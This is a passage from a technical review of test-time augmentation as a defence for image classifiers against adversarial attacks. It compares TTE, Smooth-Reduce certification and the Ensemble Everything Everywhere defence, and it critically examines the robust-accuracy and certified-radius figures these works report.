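| Flip, 1 crop, 1 flipped crop | 2.08 | 1.27 |
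| Flip, 2 crops, 2 flipped crops | 2.13 | 1.15 |
| Flip, 3 crops, 3 flipped crops | 2.38 | 1.68 |
| Flip, 4 crops, 4 flipped crops | 2.38 | 1.98 |

On CIFAR-10, a single flip achieves 71% of the best gain in the table. Four crops without a flip gain no more than one crop, and 0.24 points is 24 of the 10,000 test images. If crops behaved like newly trained networks, each of the first few should have brought a visible improvement. Averaging over shifted copies of a small image apparently helps little because their gradients are too similar to the original's or their margins are too much lower.

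Crops did relatively better on ImageNet, where one crop helped nearly as much as a flip. The way the crops were made may explain this. Feature Denoising was not trained on black borders, so Pérez and colleagues cut 224 × 224 squares from a 256 × 256 picture. Unlike padded crops, which only lose content, these crops include parts of the picture outside the central square. However, the ImageNet figures deserve less weight because, to save computation, this comparison used a single attack of 30 gradient steps. Under the full AutoAttack, at the same L∞ budget of 16/255, the network without extra views had a robust accuracy of only 4.23%.

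The same sets of views had similar effects on other defences. Across seven CIFAR-10 defences, a flip added between 0.35 and 2.17 points of robust accuracy and one crop added between 0.24 and 0.89. The flip added more than the crop for every defence except a network pre-trained on ImageNet. Across these seven defences and the CIFAR-100 versions of three of them, six of the 40 sets that contained only crops lowered robust accuracy, by at most 0.29 points, while every set with a flip raised it.

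The position of a crop seems to matter more than the number of crops. In all seven CIFAR-10 defences, three crops gave higher robust accuracy than two or four. The positions were random, but the same result would be unlikely to occur seven times if each test had drawn new ones. More likely, the tests shared the same few positions, some of which worked poorly.

### All 81 crop positions

The 4-pixel border allows 9 × 9 = 81 positions for a padded crop, including the unshifted one. To compare them all, Pérez and colleagues trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, with TRADES. Its accuracy was 80.96% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 48.64% under AutoAttack. They tested each position twice, first using the network's scores for the crop alone, then averaging them with its scores for the original image.

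With the crop alone, small shifts worked best, and most one-pixel shifts did slightly better than the unshifted picture. When the crop was combined with the original, robust accuracy tended to rise as the crop moved towards the corners, but fell again at the corners themselves.

The contrast fits the trade-off between gradient and margin. A network that receives only the crop does best when the crop keeps most of the image. When the network also receives the original, a larger shift can help despite its lower margin because the two gradients differ more, until the crop loses too much content. This is the best evidence in these experiments that diversity contributes to the gain, but it is indirect because Pérez and colleagues measured accuracies, not gradients.

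### Transformations absent from training

All the networks in the table were trained on flips and crops, so Pérez and colleagues also tested views that were absent from training, starting with a Gaussian blur, which is also a linear map. Adding blurred views to TRADES lowered robust accuracy by 2.90 to 7.40 points, depending on the filter, even though a blur would remove the fine detail that adversarial perturbations often contain. Accuracy on clean pictures also fell, from 84.92% to 76.78% with the strongest filter, so the network's margins on blurred pictures were evidently poor.

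Next, they removed one transformation at a time from the training of a TRADES network and then used it at test time.

| Training | Views at test time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With flips and crops | Original | 84.92% | 53.11% |
| With flips and crops | Original, flip | 85.07% | 54.81% |
| Without crops | Original | 82.40% | 48.64% |
| Without crops | Original, 1 crop | 81.28% | 47.04% |
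| Without crops | Original, 2 crops | 77.03% | 42.23% |
| Without crops | Original, 3 crops | 80.66% | 46.57% |
| Without crops | Original, 4 crops | 77.79% | 41.39% |
| Without flips | Original | 81.89% | 46.29% |
| Without flips | Original, flip | 82.82% | 50.19% |

When the model was trained without padded crops, every set of crops reduced performance, by amounts ranging from 1.60 points with one crop to 7.25 with four. The sets of two and four were again the worst. Pérez and colleagues conclude from the blur and crop results that TTE helps "if and only if" the test-time transformations match those used in training.

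Their own result for flips contradicts the "only if". The network trained without flips gained 3.90 points from a flip at test time, more than twice the gain of the network trained with them. A mirrored photograph still looks like a photograph, unlike a picture with a black border, which doesn't resemble the training data. The larger gain also fits the argument about invariance, because training on flips makes a network treat a picture and its mirror image more alike, so averaging adds less. Training with flips is still worthwhile, since the network trained with them was more robust even without the extra view.

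Mirroring is harmless for most objects in CIFAR-10, but it may not be for other images. *Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* (2026), which deals with medical scans, warns that flips at test time may hurt networks trained without them or applied to very asymmetric structures, though it does not report measurements of this effect. For networks trained without augmentation, it adds random noise to the scan instead.

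### Crop size and position in Smooth-Reduce

If variety in pixels were enough, smaller crops should work better, because they overlap less. Joshi and colleagues varied the size of crops relative to the picture on ImageNet. They resized the test pictures to 384 × 384, 512 × 512 and 640 × 640, instead of their usual 256 × 256, and cut sixteen 224 × 224 crops at random positions. The picture and crop sizes determine how much of the picture each crop contains and the average overlap between two random crops.

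| Picture resized to | Share of the picture in one crop | Average overlap of two random crops |
|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 77% | 91% |
| 384 × 384 | 34% | 58% |
| 512 × 512 | 19% | 33% |
| 640 × 640 | 12% | 20% |

Certified and ordinary accuracy both fell as the resizing became more extreme. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to each crop containing less information. At 640 × 640 the crops have little in common, but many must miss most of the object, and the network's errors on those crops outweigh any benefit of variety. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of lost information, because changing the crop size alters both.

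How well a network copes with magnified crops also depends on its training. *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (2026) examines the common practice of training on crops of random size. For a small vision transformer on ImageNet, the best minimum crop size fell from at least 25% of the picture's area to at most 5% when training went from 30 passes through the data to 300. A network trained for longer with the smaller minimum will have learned from much tighter crops. This would make magnified views more familiar to it, but training can't restore an object that the crop has cut away.

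Joshi and colleagues also compared random positions with a regular grid on CIFAR-10, using 25 crops each, and found no appreciable difference for either maximum or mean aggregation. They infer that the number of crops matters but the sampling method does not. If the comparison used the image sizes of their main experiment, it was a weak test, because the two sets of crops would have been so similar that they were unlikely to give different results. A 32 × 32 crop fits into a 36 × 36 image in only 25 positions, so the grid would include all of them, and 25 random draws with replacement would include about 16 of them on average.

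A more serious difficulty is that Smooth-Reduce also adds separate random noise to each crop. Even if all k crops were the same picture, their responses to noise would be uncorrelated, and averaging would reduce the variance from noise by a factor of k. The improvement over standard smoothing therefore doesn't show how diverse the crops are. Joshi and colleagues apply the variance formula for ensembles to their method on the grounds that the crops come from "independent sampling matrices", meaning that each position is drawn independently. But the crops' scores aren't independent, since the crops still share most of their pixels and are scored by the same network.

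### Work on test-time views in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of test-time augmentation mostly measure accuracy or uncertainty on clean images. *StableTTA* (Li, Cheng and Gu, 2026) comes closest to measuring diversity. They report that the variance of a network's logits across randomly transformed copies of an image is 0.005 for flips and 0.01 for crops, and conclude that networks are nearly insensitive to both. Their ImageNet accuracy figures, obtained by averaging the logits over 32 random copies, are mostly consistent with this.

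| Transformation of the copies | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| Flip | 57.4% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Padded crop | 55.5% | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Rotation, shift, rescaling and shear | 51.6% | 76.8% | 80.3% |

AlexNet dates from 2012, the ResNet-50 was trained with a modern recipe, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. The last row combines rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to a tenth of the picture, scale changes of up to 10% and some shear. These transformations are stronger than the crops in Smooth-Reduce, but the ResNet's loss of four points shows how quickly affine transformations can stop being useful. StableTTA's own large gains come from mixing several pictures that mostly belong to the same class, so they are not evidence about views of a single picture.

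Two views can have nearly the same logits but different gradients, so they can be vulnerable to different perturbations. TTE's results suggest this, since a flip hardly changed the clean accuracy of TRADES but raised its accuracy under attack by 1.70 points.

Accuracy on clean pictures can also improve without any diversity. In a second method, Li and colleagues run the network once and crop its last feature map instead of the picture. They classify the full map and two cropped versions of it, then average the logits. This raised the accuracy of an older ResNet-50 from 76.13% to 77.46% with almost no extra computation. In a ResNet, only an average over positions and a linear layer follow this feature map, so averaging the three sets of logits is equivalent to a single pass that gives the central positions more weight. The improvement came from this reweighting, without any disagreement between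 members. Part of the benefit of ordinary crops on clean pictures may also come from giving the centre more weight.

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at a probability of 99%, flipping the picture changed the size of this set for 75% of ImageNet pictures. Flips therefore affect a network's scores, but partly among unlikely classes whose order doesn't change the predicted label.

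They also learned a weight for each of twelve augmentations, choosing the weights that gave the best classification. Blur, reduced sharpness and shear always received a weight of zero, while shifts and contrast stretching always received a positive weight. The zero for blur is consistent with TTE's losses from Gaussian filtering. The learned weights reduced the average set for ImageNet from 37.8 classes to 31.2, and a plain average with one random crop and one flip did nearly as well, at 31.7. Many of the twelve augmentations were not used to train the network, so test-time augmentations don't strictly need to match those used in training if the weights can exclude the harmful views. However, these weights were chosen for accuracy, and the best weights against an attacker could be different.

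### No direct comparison with separately trained networks

None of these works compares views of one network with separately trained networks, either by their correlation or by the angle between their pulled-back gradients. The variance that Li and colleagues give for flips and crops can't replace that comparison, because it measures how much the scores differ between views of a clean picture, while ζ measures how much two members' scores move together when the picture changes.

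Such a comparison would require little computation. One could compute the gradients of several networks that differ only in their random seed on the same pictures, then compute the pulled-back gradients of several views for one of those networks. If crops or flips had an average cosine below the 0.82 of Horváth and colleagues' ResNet20 networks, they would reduce sensitivity to small perturbations more than the same number of extra networks. If the cosine were close to 1, ten crops would be little better than one.

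## Do multiple views make a network harder to attack in practice?

Flips and crops raise accuracy under attack, but only by about one to three percentage points when the network is already robust. In their main experiments, Pérez and colleagues ran AutoAttack, with and without extra views, on seven published CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. They used an L∞ budget of 8/255. For a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, they lowered the budget to 2/255 because the usual one reduces its accuracy to about zero. On ImageNet, they tested Feature Denoising at 16/255.

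| Network | Clean accuracy, one view | Clean accuracy, several views | Robust accuracy, one view | Robust accuracy, several views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with early stopping | 86.84% | 86.86% | 51.46% | 54.17% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 85.14% | 53.11% | 55.49% |
| Pre-training on ImageNet | 87.11% | 87.13% | 54.92% | 56.43% |
| MART (focuses on misclassified pictures) | 87.50% | 87.79% | 56.75% | 58.94% |
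| HYDRA (a pruned robust network) | 88.98% | 88.82% | 57.64% | 60.38% |
| AWP (also perturbs the weights in training) | 88.25% | 88.07% | 60.53% | 61.99% |
| Gowal and colleagues' network | 89.48% | 89.41% | 63.29% | 64.55% |
| Feature Denoising, ImageNet, 16/255 | 65.32% | 65.87% | 4.23% | 6.44% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.58% | 93.42% | 16.18% | 29.81% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, 2/255 | 76.66% | 77.57% | 0.72% | 1.68% |

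The seven robust CIFAR-10 networks gained an average of 2.04 points in robust accuracy, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The two most robust networks gained least, much as ensembles gained less when their networks were better trained. These figures slightly overstate the benefit, because Pérez and colleagues report the best set of views for each network and chose it using the test images. For TRADES, the best set gained 2.38 points, while the average over all thirteen sets they tried was 1.4.

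For three robust CIFAR-100 networks, the reported mean gain is 1.29 points. This includes a gain of 1.19 points for the network pre-trained on ImageNet, but the two accuracies listed for that network, 28.61% and 29.50%, differ by only 0.89. Using 0.89 lowers the mean to 1.19 points. On ImageNet, the gain of 2.21 points is about half of the original robust accuracy, but the network still misclassifies more than 93% of the attacked pictures.

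The ordinary ResNet-18 gained 13.63 points on CIFAR-10, far more than any robust network, though at a quarter of the budget.

### Attacking through all the views

Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. If the gradient does not lead towards nearby adversarial examples, the attack fails even though those examples exist. This problem, called gradient masking, is common with defences that transform the input, because some transformations have no useful gradient and others are random, which makes the gradient change from one run to the next.

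Pérez and colleagues chose views that let an attacker compute the exact gradient of the averaged scores. Flips and padded crops only rearrange pixels, and the crop positions stay fixed after the first random draw.

AutoAttack consists of four attacks, and an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Two, APGD-CE and APGD-T, take repeated gradient steps with an automatic step size, and APGD-T aims at specific wrong classes. The third, FAB-T, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square, randomly alters square regions of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. It doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't stop it.

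As a further check, Pérez and colleagues varied the number of steps and the budget of APGD-T. They used a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and the largest set, which had ten views.

| APGD-T attack | Accuracy, one view | Accuracy, ten views |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, 8/255 | 49.92% | 52.11% |
| 10 steps, 8/255 | 49.12% | 51.54% |
| 50 steps, 8/255 | 48.71% | 51.41% |
| 100 steps, 8/255 | 48.69% | 51.40% |
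| 100 steps, 16/255 | 15.84% | 18.85% |
| 100 steps, 32/255 | 0.72% | 0.95% |
| 100 steps, 64/255 | 0.00% | 0.01% |

Accuracy levelled off after about 50 steps, with and without the views, which suggests that a 100-step attack was long enough. A budget of 64/255 allows changes of a quarter of the brightness range. That should be enough to fool any classifier, so an accuracy well above zero would have suggested that the attack was failing. Pérez and colleagues also note that the gradient attacks did more damage than Square, the reverse of what one might expect if the gradients were masked.

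Averaged over the seven robust CIFAR-10 networks, the gain from views was 1.98 points under APGD-T but only 0.67 under Square. This could mean that the views hinder gradient attacks slightly more than they should, or it could reflect that Square is a weaker attack and fools fewer pictures even without views. One could test this by computing adversarial examples on the network without views, or on different subsets of the views, and checking whether any of them fool the full set where the direct attack failed.

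### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, claimed much larger gains from using several versions of a picture, without any adversarial training. They shrink a 32 × 32 picture to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4, then enlarge these copies to full size. They alter the original and each copy with random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels and small random changes in contrast and colour. They then stack the four versions into one input with twelve colour channels instead of three. The network classifies the stack in a single run, rather than classifying each version separately as in TTE.

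The method combines several answers from different depths of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attach a linear classifier to each layer, because they found that an attack on the final answer hardly affects the earlier layers. In a ResNet152, a picture of a dog altered so that the last layer classifies it as a car still produces mostly dog-like features in earlier layers. Attacks on early or middle layers likewise mainly affected the layers near their target.

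An average of these answers would be easy to exploit, since an attacker could raise one classifier's score for a wrong class until it dominates the result. Max aggregation would be even more vulnerable. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore propose CrossMax, a rule inspired by auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. It starts with a table of logits that has a row for each classifier and a column for each class.

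1. Subtract the highest value in each row from that row. Every classifier now gives its preferred class a score of 0 and all others a negative score or, in a tie, 0.
2. Subtract the highest value in each column from that column. Every class now has a score of 0 from the classifier that favours it most.
3. For each class, take the median over the classifiers. When the classifiers belong to layers of one network, take the third-highest score instead, because early layers are less accurate.
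4. Return the class with the highest result.

In the following example, three classifiers of equal quality score a picture of a cat, and an attacker has fooled only classifier C.

| Classifier | Logits for cat, dog, car | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, 0 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, 0, −4 |
| B | 3, 0, 1 | 0, −3, −2 | 0, −1, −2 |
| C | 0, 0, 12 | −12, −12, 0 | −12, −10, 0 |

The mean logits are 2.3 for cat, 0.7 for dog and 4.3 for car, so mean aggregation returns the wrong class. The medians after step 2 are 0, −1 and −2, and CrossMax returns cat. A plain median of the logits would also have returned cat here. However, in a test with ten separately trained ResNet-18 networks, a plain median did no better than the mean at 8/255. Both were close to 0% accuracy, while CrossMax was 17 times as accurate.

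Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the two subtractions separately and together at 4/255. Robust accuracy was 4% with neither, 4% with the first alone, 0% with the second alone and 22% with both in the right order. They concluded from this and a similar experiment that CrossMax was very unlikely to be masking gradients. But measured accuracy rises both when a network resists attacks and when its gradients point attacks in the wrong direction, so such a comparison can't distinguish the two.

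The headline figures came from the version of AutoAttack for randomized classifiers, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. On 128 CIFAR-10 images, the stacked input alone gave a robust accuracy of 41%. Combining the layers with CrossMax raised it to 53%, and combining three such networks, trained separately, raised it to 72%, so the best figure still required an ensemble. On CIFAR-100, three networks reached 48%, compared with 42.67% for the best entry on the RobustBench leaderboard. Light adversarial training raised the figures to 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100. With a sample of 128 images, the uncertainty is about eight points either way, which is small compared with the claimed effect.

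Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that when they changed a picture to increase the score of some class, the changes often looked to a person like features of that class. This suggests robustness, because attacks on robust networks tend to produce recognisable shapes, whereas attacks on ordinary networks usually produce what looks like noise.

### How a stronger attack changed the result

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and reproduced the high scores under AutoAttack. They then built their own attack from known techniques. It starts from projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the picture a small step in the direction that increases the loss and brings it back within the budget if it leaves. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 test pictures,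 averaged over ten runs, as they added further techniques.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that uses the mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging the gradient over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
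| Combined with a second attack based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax lowered accuracy more than any other technique added to plain PGD, on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues computed the perturbations on a copy of the network that averaged its layers' answers, then applied them to the real defence. These perturbations were much more effective than ones computed on the defence directly, which suggests that CrossMax had mainly prevented the attack from finding them rather than made the network harder to fool. One likely reason is that, for each class, a median or third-highest score depends on a single layer at a time, and this layer can change with every step of the attack.

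Randomness caused the other part of the problem. The defence adds new noise and shifts in every run, so a direction that increases the loss in one run may decrease it in the next. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around a picture and found it full of sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when they kept the random choices fixed. Their attack uses a technique called expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over up to 100 random draws to find a direction that works for most of them. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had used the version of AutoAttack designed for random classifiers, but it wasn't strong enough for this defence.

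An existing test could have revealed the weakness earlier. The tester retrains only the network's last layer, so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and then runs the original attack. An adequate attack should always find one, but the original one succeeded in 60% of cases.

Recognisable perturbations turned out to be weak evidence of robustness. Robust networks often have them, but a network can have them without being robust, as Zhang and colleagues point out with reference to an older defence called ME-Net. The attacks also produced images of a chosen class when the perturbation had no limit. That is weak evidence of how they perform within a budget of 8/255, where the attack has to find a much more specific direction.

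The first version of the re-evaluation also contained a serious error. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured the limit for each stage from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture, so the perturbations grew to ten times the allowed size. After Fort discovered the bug, Zhang and colleagues corrected their results and added those of a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. They also now save the attacked pictures so that an independent program can test them. The figures in the table come from the corrected version.

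The defence still does slightly better than an ordinary network, which would score close to zero at this budget. But its 11% on CIFAR-10 is far below the 53% of a single TRADES network. The re-evaluation doesn't cover the versions with adversarial training, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released those networks. The 78% and 51% reported for those versions are therefore untested by this stronger attack, and there is little reason to trust them given how far the other figures fell.

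### Why the smaller gain has held up better

With TTE, most of the robustness comes from the network's training. TRADES without extra views classifies 53.11% of attacked pictures correctly, so a perfect attack on the views could remove only the 2.38 points they add. *Ensemble everything everywhere* did not build on a robust network. Almost all of its measured robustness depended on the attack failing to find adversarial examples, and most of it disappeared when a better attack found them.

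Adversarial training also makes the evaluation more reliable. It usually makes the loss change more smoothly around a picture, so a gradient remains useful for several attack steps. TTE averages a fixed set of views, so every view contributes to the gradient. The two techniques that sharply reduced the accuracy of *Ensemble everything everywhere* have no direct equivalent here, because TTE already uses the mean and has no random draws to average over.

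This makes TTE's gain more credible, but the evidence for it is uneven. All the robust accuracies in the first table come from AutoAttack with gradients through every view, so the attack took the defence into account. The checks with different step counts and budgets covered only the TRADES ResNet-18. These checks are weaker than an adaptive attack designed to defeat TTE, and the case of *Ensemble everything everywhere* shows that a defence can still mask gradients at small budgets even if attacks succeed at very large ones.

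The gain of 13.63 points for the ordinary ResNet-18 deserves the most caution, because the network has no adversarial training and the paper's checks for gradient masking were on a different network. The result is still better tested than one from a random defence would be, since the views are fixed and differentiable. Gradients also plausibly differ more between views in an ordinary network, and so cancel more. However, an attacker can look for a direction that works on all the views, and the gain at 2/255 may not carry over to 8/255.

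### Defences from 2025 and 2026

More recent work also shows a gap between ordinary and adaptive attacks. In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shift the image by every whole number of pixels up to a chosen distance in each direction, which gives 49 views for a distance of three. They run the network on each view, shift the features back into place and average them before the final layer. Because the remaining steps of a ResNet are linear, this is nearly the same as averaging the logits, as TTE does, apart from border effects.

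On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the shifts raised accuracy from 45.90% to 53.68% under the worst of four attacks on each picture, all of which ignored the defence. When the attacker used the gradients through all the views, accuracy fell to 50.95%, so the gain shrank by about a third, to five points. Lao and colleagues also measured 50.60% for TTE on this network, but only under the attacks that ignore the defence. They give no AutoAttack result for TTE or for their own method against the informed attacker.

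Lao and colleagues' AutoAttack results for other networks are hard to interpret. They report that the shifts raised TRADES from 46.81% to 54.02%, but Pérez and colleagues measured 53.11% for TRADES without extra views, with the same clean accuracy of 84.92%. If that baseline is right, the gain is less than one point. For an MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions, the shifts raised accuracy at 8/255 from 0.03% to 65.38% without adversarial training. They give no result against an informed attacker for this network, so the figure is no better established than the early claims for *Ensemble everything everywhere*.

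They also consider the informed attack's memory use an advantage, since it needs about 10.6 gigabytes for one ImageNet picture, compared with 0.35 for a standard attack. This is weak protection because many graphics cards have that much memory. An attacker can also process the views one at a time and add up their gradients, which takes longer but needs far less memory.

They also measured how similarly an informed attack changes the features of different shifted views in a small vision transformer. The average correlation between these changes was between 0.09 and 0.41, depending on the layer, and 0.36 in the last block. Using 0.36 for ζ in the formula for ensembles, averaging 49 views reduces the size of the change by about 39%. The reduction would be 86% if the views were uncorrelated, as Lao and colleagues assume in their theoretical estimate. The value for separately trained ResNet20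 networks is much higher, at 0.82, but it describes how their scores respond to random noise, so the two values don't show that shifts provide more diversity than new networks.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) studies networks that keep updating themselves on unlabelled pictures after deployment. An attacked picture can cause a wrong answer and also spoil the updates that affect later pictures. The paper's method, SAFER, makes four randomly altered copies of each picture, always with blur or another filter that removes fine detail. It discards the view whose features agree least with the rest and takes a weighted average of the answers from the others.

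The main tests of SAFER use transferred attacks, in which the attacker computes the perturbations on another network and has no access to the defended one. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, SAFER raised the accuracy of one self-updating network from 27.83% to 79.83% with perturbations of up to 8/255 on every picture. A plain average over the same kind of views reached 76.78%. Compressing each picture as a JPEG, without extra views, reached 75.82%, so most of this gain came from removing the fine detail of the perturbation.

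Unlike Lao and colleagues, Koziak and Guo also report results for an informed attacker against a network without adversarial training. On the paintings in PACS, SAFER's accuracy was about 73% under transferred attacks. When the attacker averaged gradients over eight random draws at each step, accuracy fell to between 6% and 7%, compared with 1% to 2% without SAFER. The plain average and the reliability weights failed in almost the same way, so a better rule for combining the random views would probably not have made the defence work.

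## How does Smooth-Reduce certify a prediction from crops, and what did it report?

SAFER's accuracy collapsed when the attacker accounted for its random views. Smooth-Reduce also combines noisy views of one picture, but Joshi and colleagues designed it to return a certified radius, which should hold whatever the attacker knows. It works with any network that is already robust to noise, without further training.

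### One vote from k crops

Smooth-Reduce follows the CERTIFY procedure of Cohen and colleagues, except that each vote comes from k noisy crops instead of one noisy picture.

1. Enlarge the picture and cut k crops from it, each of the size the network expects. These crops stay the same until the end.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every crop and run the network on all k of them.
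3. Combine the k sets of class scores by mean or max aggregation. The class with the highest combined score gets one vote.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 100 rounds to choose the candidate class, then for n fresh rounds, normally 100,000, to count its votes. Convert the count to a radius, or abstain, as in CERTIFY.

With 25 crops, 100,000 rounds take 2.5 million network runs per picture. At the speed Cohen and colleagues measured on one graphics card, a CIFAR-10 picture would take about six minutes. An ImageNet picture with 16 crops would take about half an hour, so 500 would take about ten days.

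The two ways of combining scores can return different classes. Suppose that three noisy crops of a cat give the class "cat" probabilities of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30, and "dog" 0.30, 0.35 and 0.65. The means are 0.48 for cat and 0.43 for dog, so mean aggregation votes for cat. The maxima are 0.60 and 0.65, so max aggregation votes for dog because of a single crop. (Joshi and colleagues average logits for the mean, and convert each crop's logits to probabilities only for the maximum.)

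### Where the noise enters

The paper describes the noise in several ways that don't agree. Its Equation 3 defines the classifier as

the class c with the highest average, over z, of AGGREGATE(f_c(x₁ + z), …, f_c(xₖ + z)),

where x₁, …, xₖ are the crops and f_c is the network's score for class c. This formula has one noise vector z for all the crops. The pseudocode instead draws a separate vector for every crop in every round, and the text also calls for independent noise on each crop. The corollary that is supposed to justify the radius adds noise to the whole picture x, before any cropping.

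Equation 3 uses a single z, but the crops start at different positions, so the same pixel of the picture receives a different entry of z in each crop. The equation is therefore not equivalent to adding noise before cropping.

The project page of Joshi and colleagues says only that noise is added to every crop, which fits both Equation 3 and the pseudocode. There appears to be no public code that would show which version produced the results. The choice affects whether the radii are valid, because Cohen and colleagues proved their theorem for noise added to the input that the attacker perturbs.

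### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For CIFAR-10, Joshi and colleagues used published ResNet-110 networks trained with SmoothAdv. They certified the first 500 test images, enlarging each from 32 × 32 to 36 × 36 and cutting 25 crops of 32 × 32. For ImageNet, they resized 500 randomly chosen images to 256 × 256 and cut 4, 8 or 16 crops of 224 × 224 from each. They call the ImageNet network a ResNet-20, which is probably a mistake for ResNet-50. In the table, "standard smoothing" means the usual procedure, without crops.

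| Dataset | Method | ACR, σ = 0.25 | ACR, σ = 0.5 | ACR, σ = 1.0 | Abstention, σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard smoothing | 0.605 | 0.899 | 1.185 | 25.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Max over crops | 0.713 | 1.269 | 2.040 | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean over crops | 0.759 | 1.426 | 2.665 | 3.0% |
| ImageNet | Standard smoothing | 0.729 | 1.327 | 2.204 | 22.0% |
| ImageNet | Max over crops | 0.767 | 1.453 | 2.611 | 10.8% |
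| ImageNet | Mean over crops | 0.786 | 1.513 | 2.931 | 4.8% |

Mean aggregation has the highest ACR and the lowest abstention rate throughout, and its lead grows with the noise. At σ = 1.0, its ACR is more than double that of standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and a third higher on ImageNet.

Mean aggregation abstained less often than standard smoothing, but most of its additional answers seem to be wrong. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, standard smoothing classified 50% of images correctly, abstained on 25.8%, and got about 24% wrong. Mean aggregation classified 57% correctly, abstained on 3%, and got 40% wrong. If both were tested on the same images, about seven in ten of the additional answers were errors.

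Joshi and colleagues also added crops to networks trained with MACER, which directly maximises the certified radius during training. At σ = 1.0, mean aggregation raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.0 from 18% to 38%. They report that abstention fell from 57.6% to 2.0%, but the 57.6% is suspect. For MACER without crops, the abstention rate and the accuracy at radius 0 add up to 99.6% at all three noise levels. Either the network almost never gave a wrong answer or, more plausibly, the reported abstention rate includes wrong answers.

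### Why the average radii are unreliable

Several of the reported ACRs are impossibly high. With 100,000 rounds, no radius can exceed about 3.81σ. Joshi and colleagues define ACR with wrong answers counted as zero. Standard smoothing classified 37% of ImageNet pictures correctly at σ = 1.0, so its ACR can be at most 0.37 × 3.81 = 1.41, but they report 2.204.

The certified accuracies give a tighter limit on ACR, because ACR is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, this area is at most 0.60 for standard smoothing, 1.18 for max aggregation and 1.76 for mean aggregation. The reported ACRs are higher, at 1.185, 2.04 and 2.665.

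Averaging only over correctly classified pictures would explain the ImageNet figures. The ACR of standard smoothing at σ = 1.0 is about 2.2 when calculated this way from the certified accuracies, and the other eight ImageNet values are also close to the published ones. This calculation assumes 10,000 rounds instead of the stated 100,000. The ImageNet results at σ = 1.0 also suggest fewer rounds, because they all fall to zero by radius 3.5 and the largest certifiable radius with 10,000 rounds is about 3.2. The CIFAR-10 values don't fit this explanation.

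The problem undermines the paper's comparison with ensembles. Joshi and colleagues compare their ACRs with those of Horváth and colleagues, which are 0.788 on CIFAR-10 and 1.108 on ImageNet at σ = 1.0. By these figures, even one network without crops would beat an ensemble by a wide margin. But Horváth and colleagues measured an ACR of 1.011 for a single SmoothAdv network on ImageNet, less than half of what Joshi and colleagues report for the same training method.

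The ImageNet comparison also depends on the base network. Joshi and colleagues tested SmoothAdv networks trained with two different attacks, PGD and DDN. With the mean over 16 crops at σ = 1.0, ordinary accuracy was 44% for the PGD network and 55% for the DDN network. They give 37% for standard smoothing without naming its network, but the published ACRs match the PGD results, so the 37% probably comes from the PGD network. If so, using crops adds seven points, and changing the network adds the other 11.

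### Certified accuracy beside that of ten trained networks

Certified accuracies allow a better comparison because they don't depend on how one averages the radii. The table below gives them for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. The last row is the ensemble of ten Consistency networks from Horváth and colleagues, which had the highest ACR they reported at this noise level.

| Base classifier | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
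|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SmoothAdv network | 72% | 50% | 31% | 10% | 0% |
| Max over 25 crops | 73% | 64% | 55% | 43% | 36% |
| Mean over 25 crops | 74% | 69% | 66% | 61% | 58% |
| Ten trained networks | 65.0% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% | 19.8% |

At radius 1.5, averaging over crops raised certified accuracy by 51 points, while the ten trained networks gained less than four points over their best member. Slightly shifted and magnified copies of a picture are very unlikely to provide that much more useful diversity than ten training runs.

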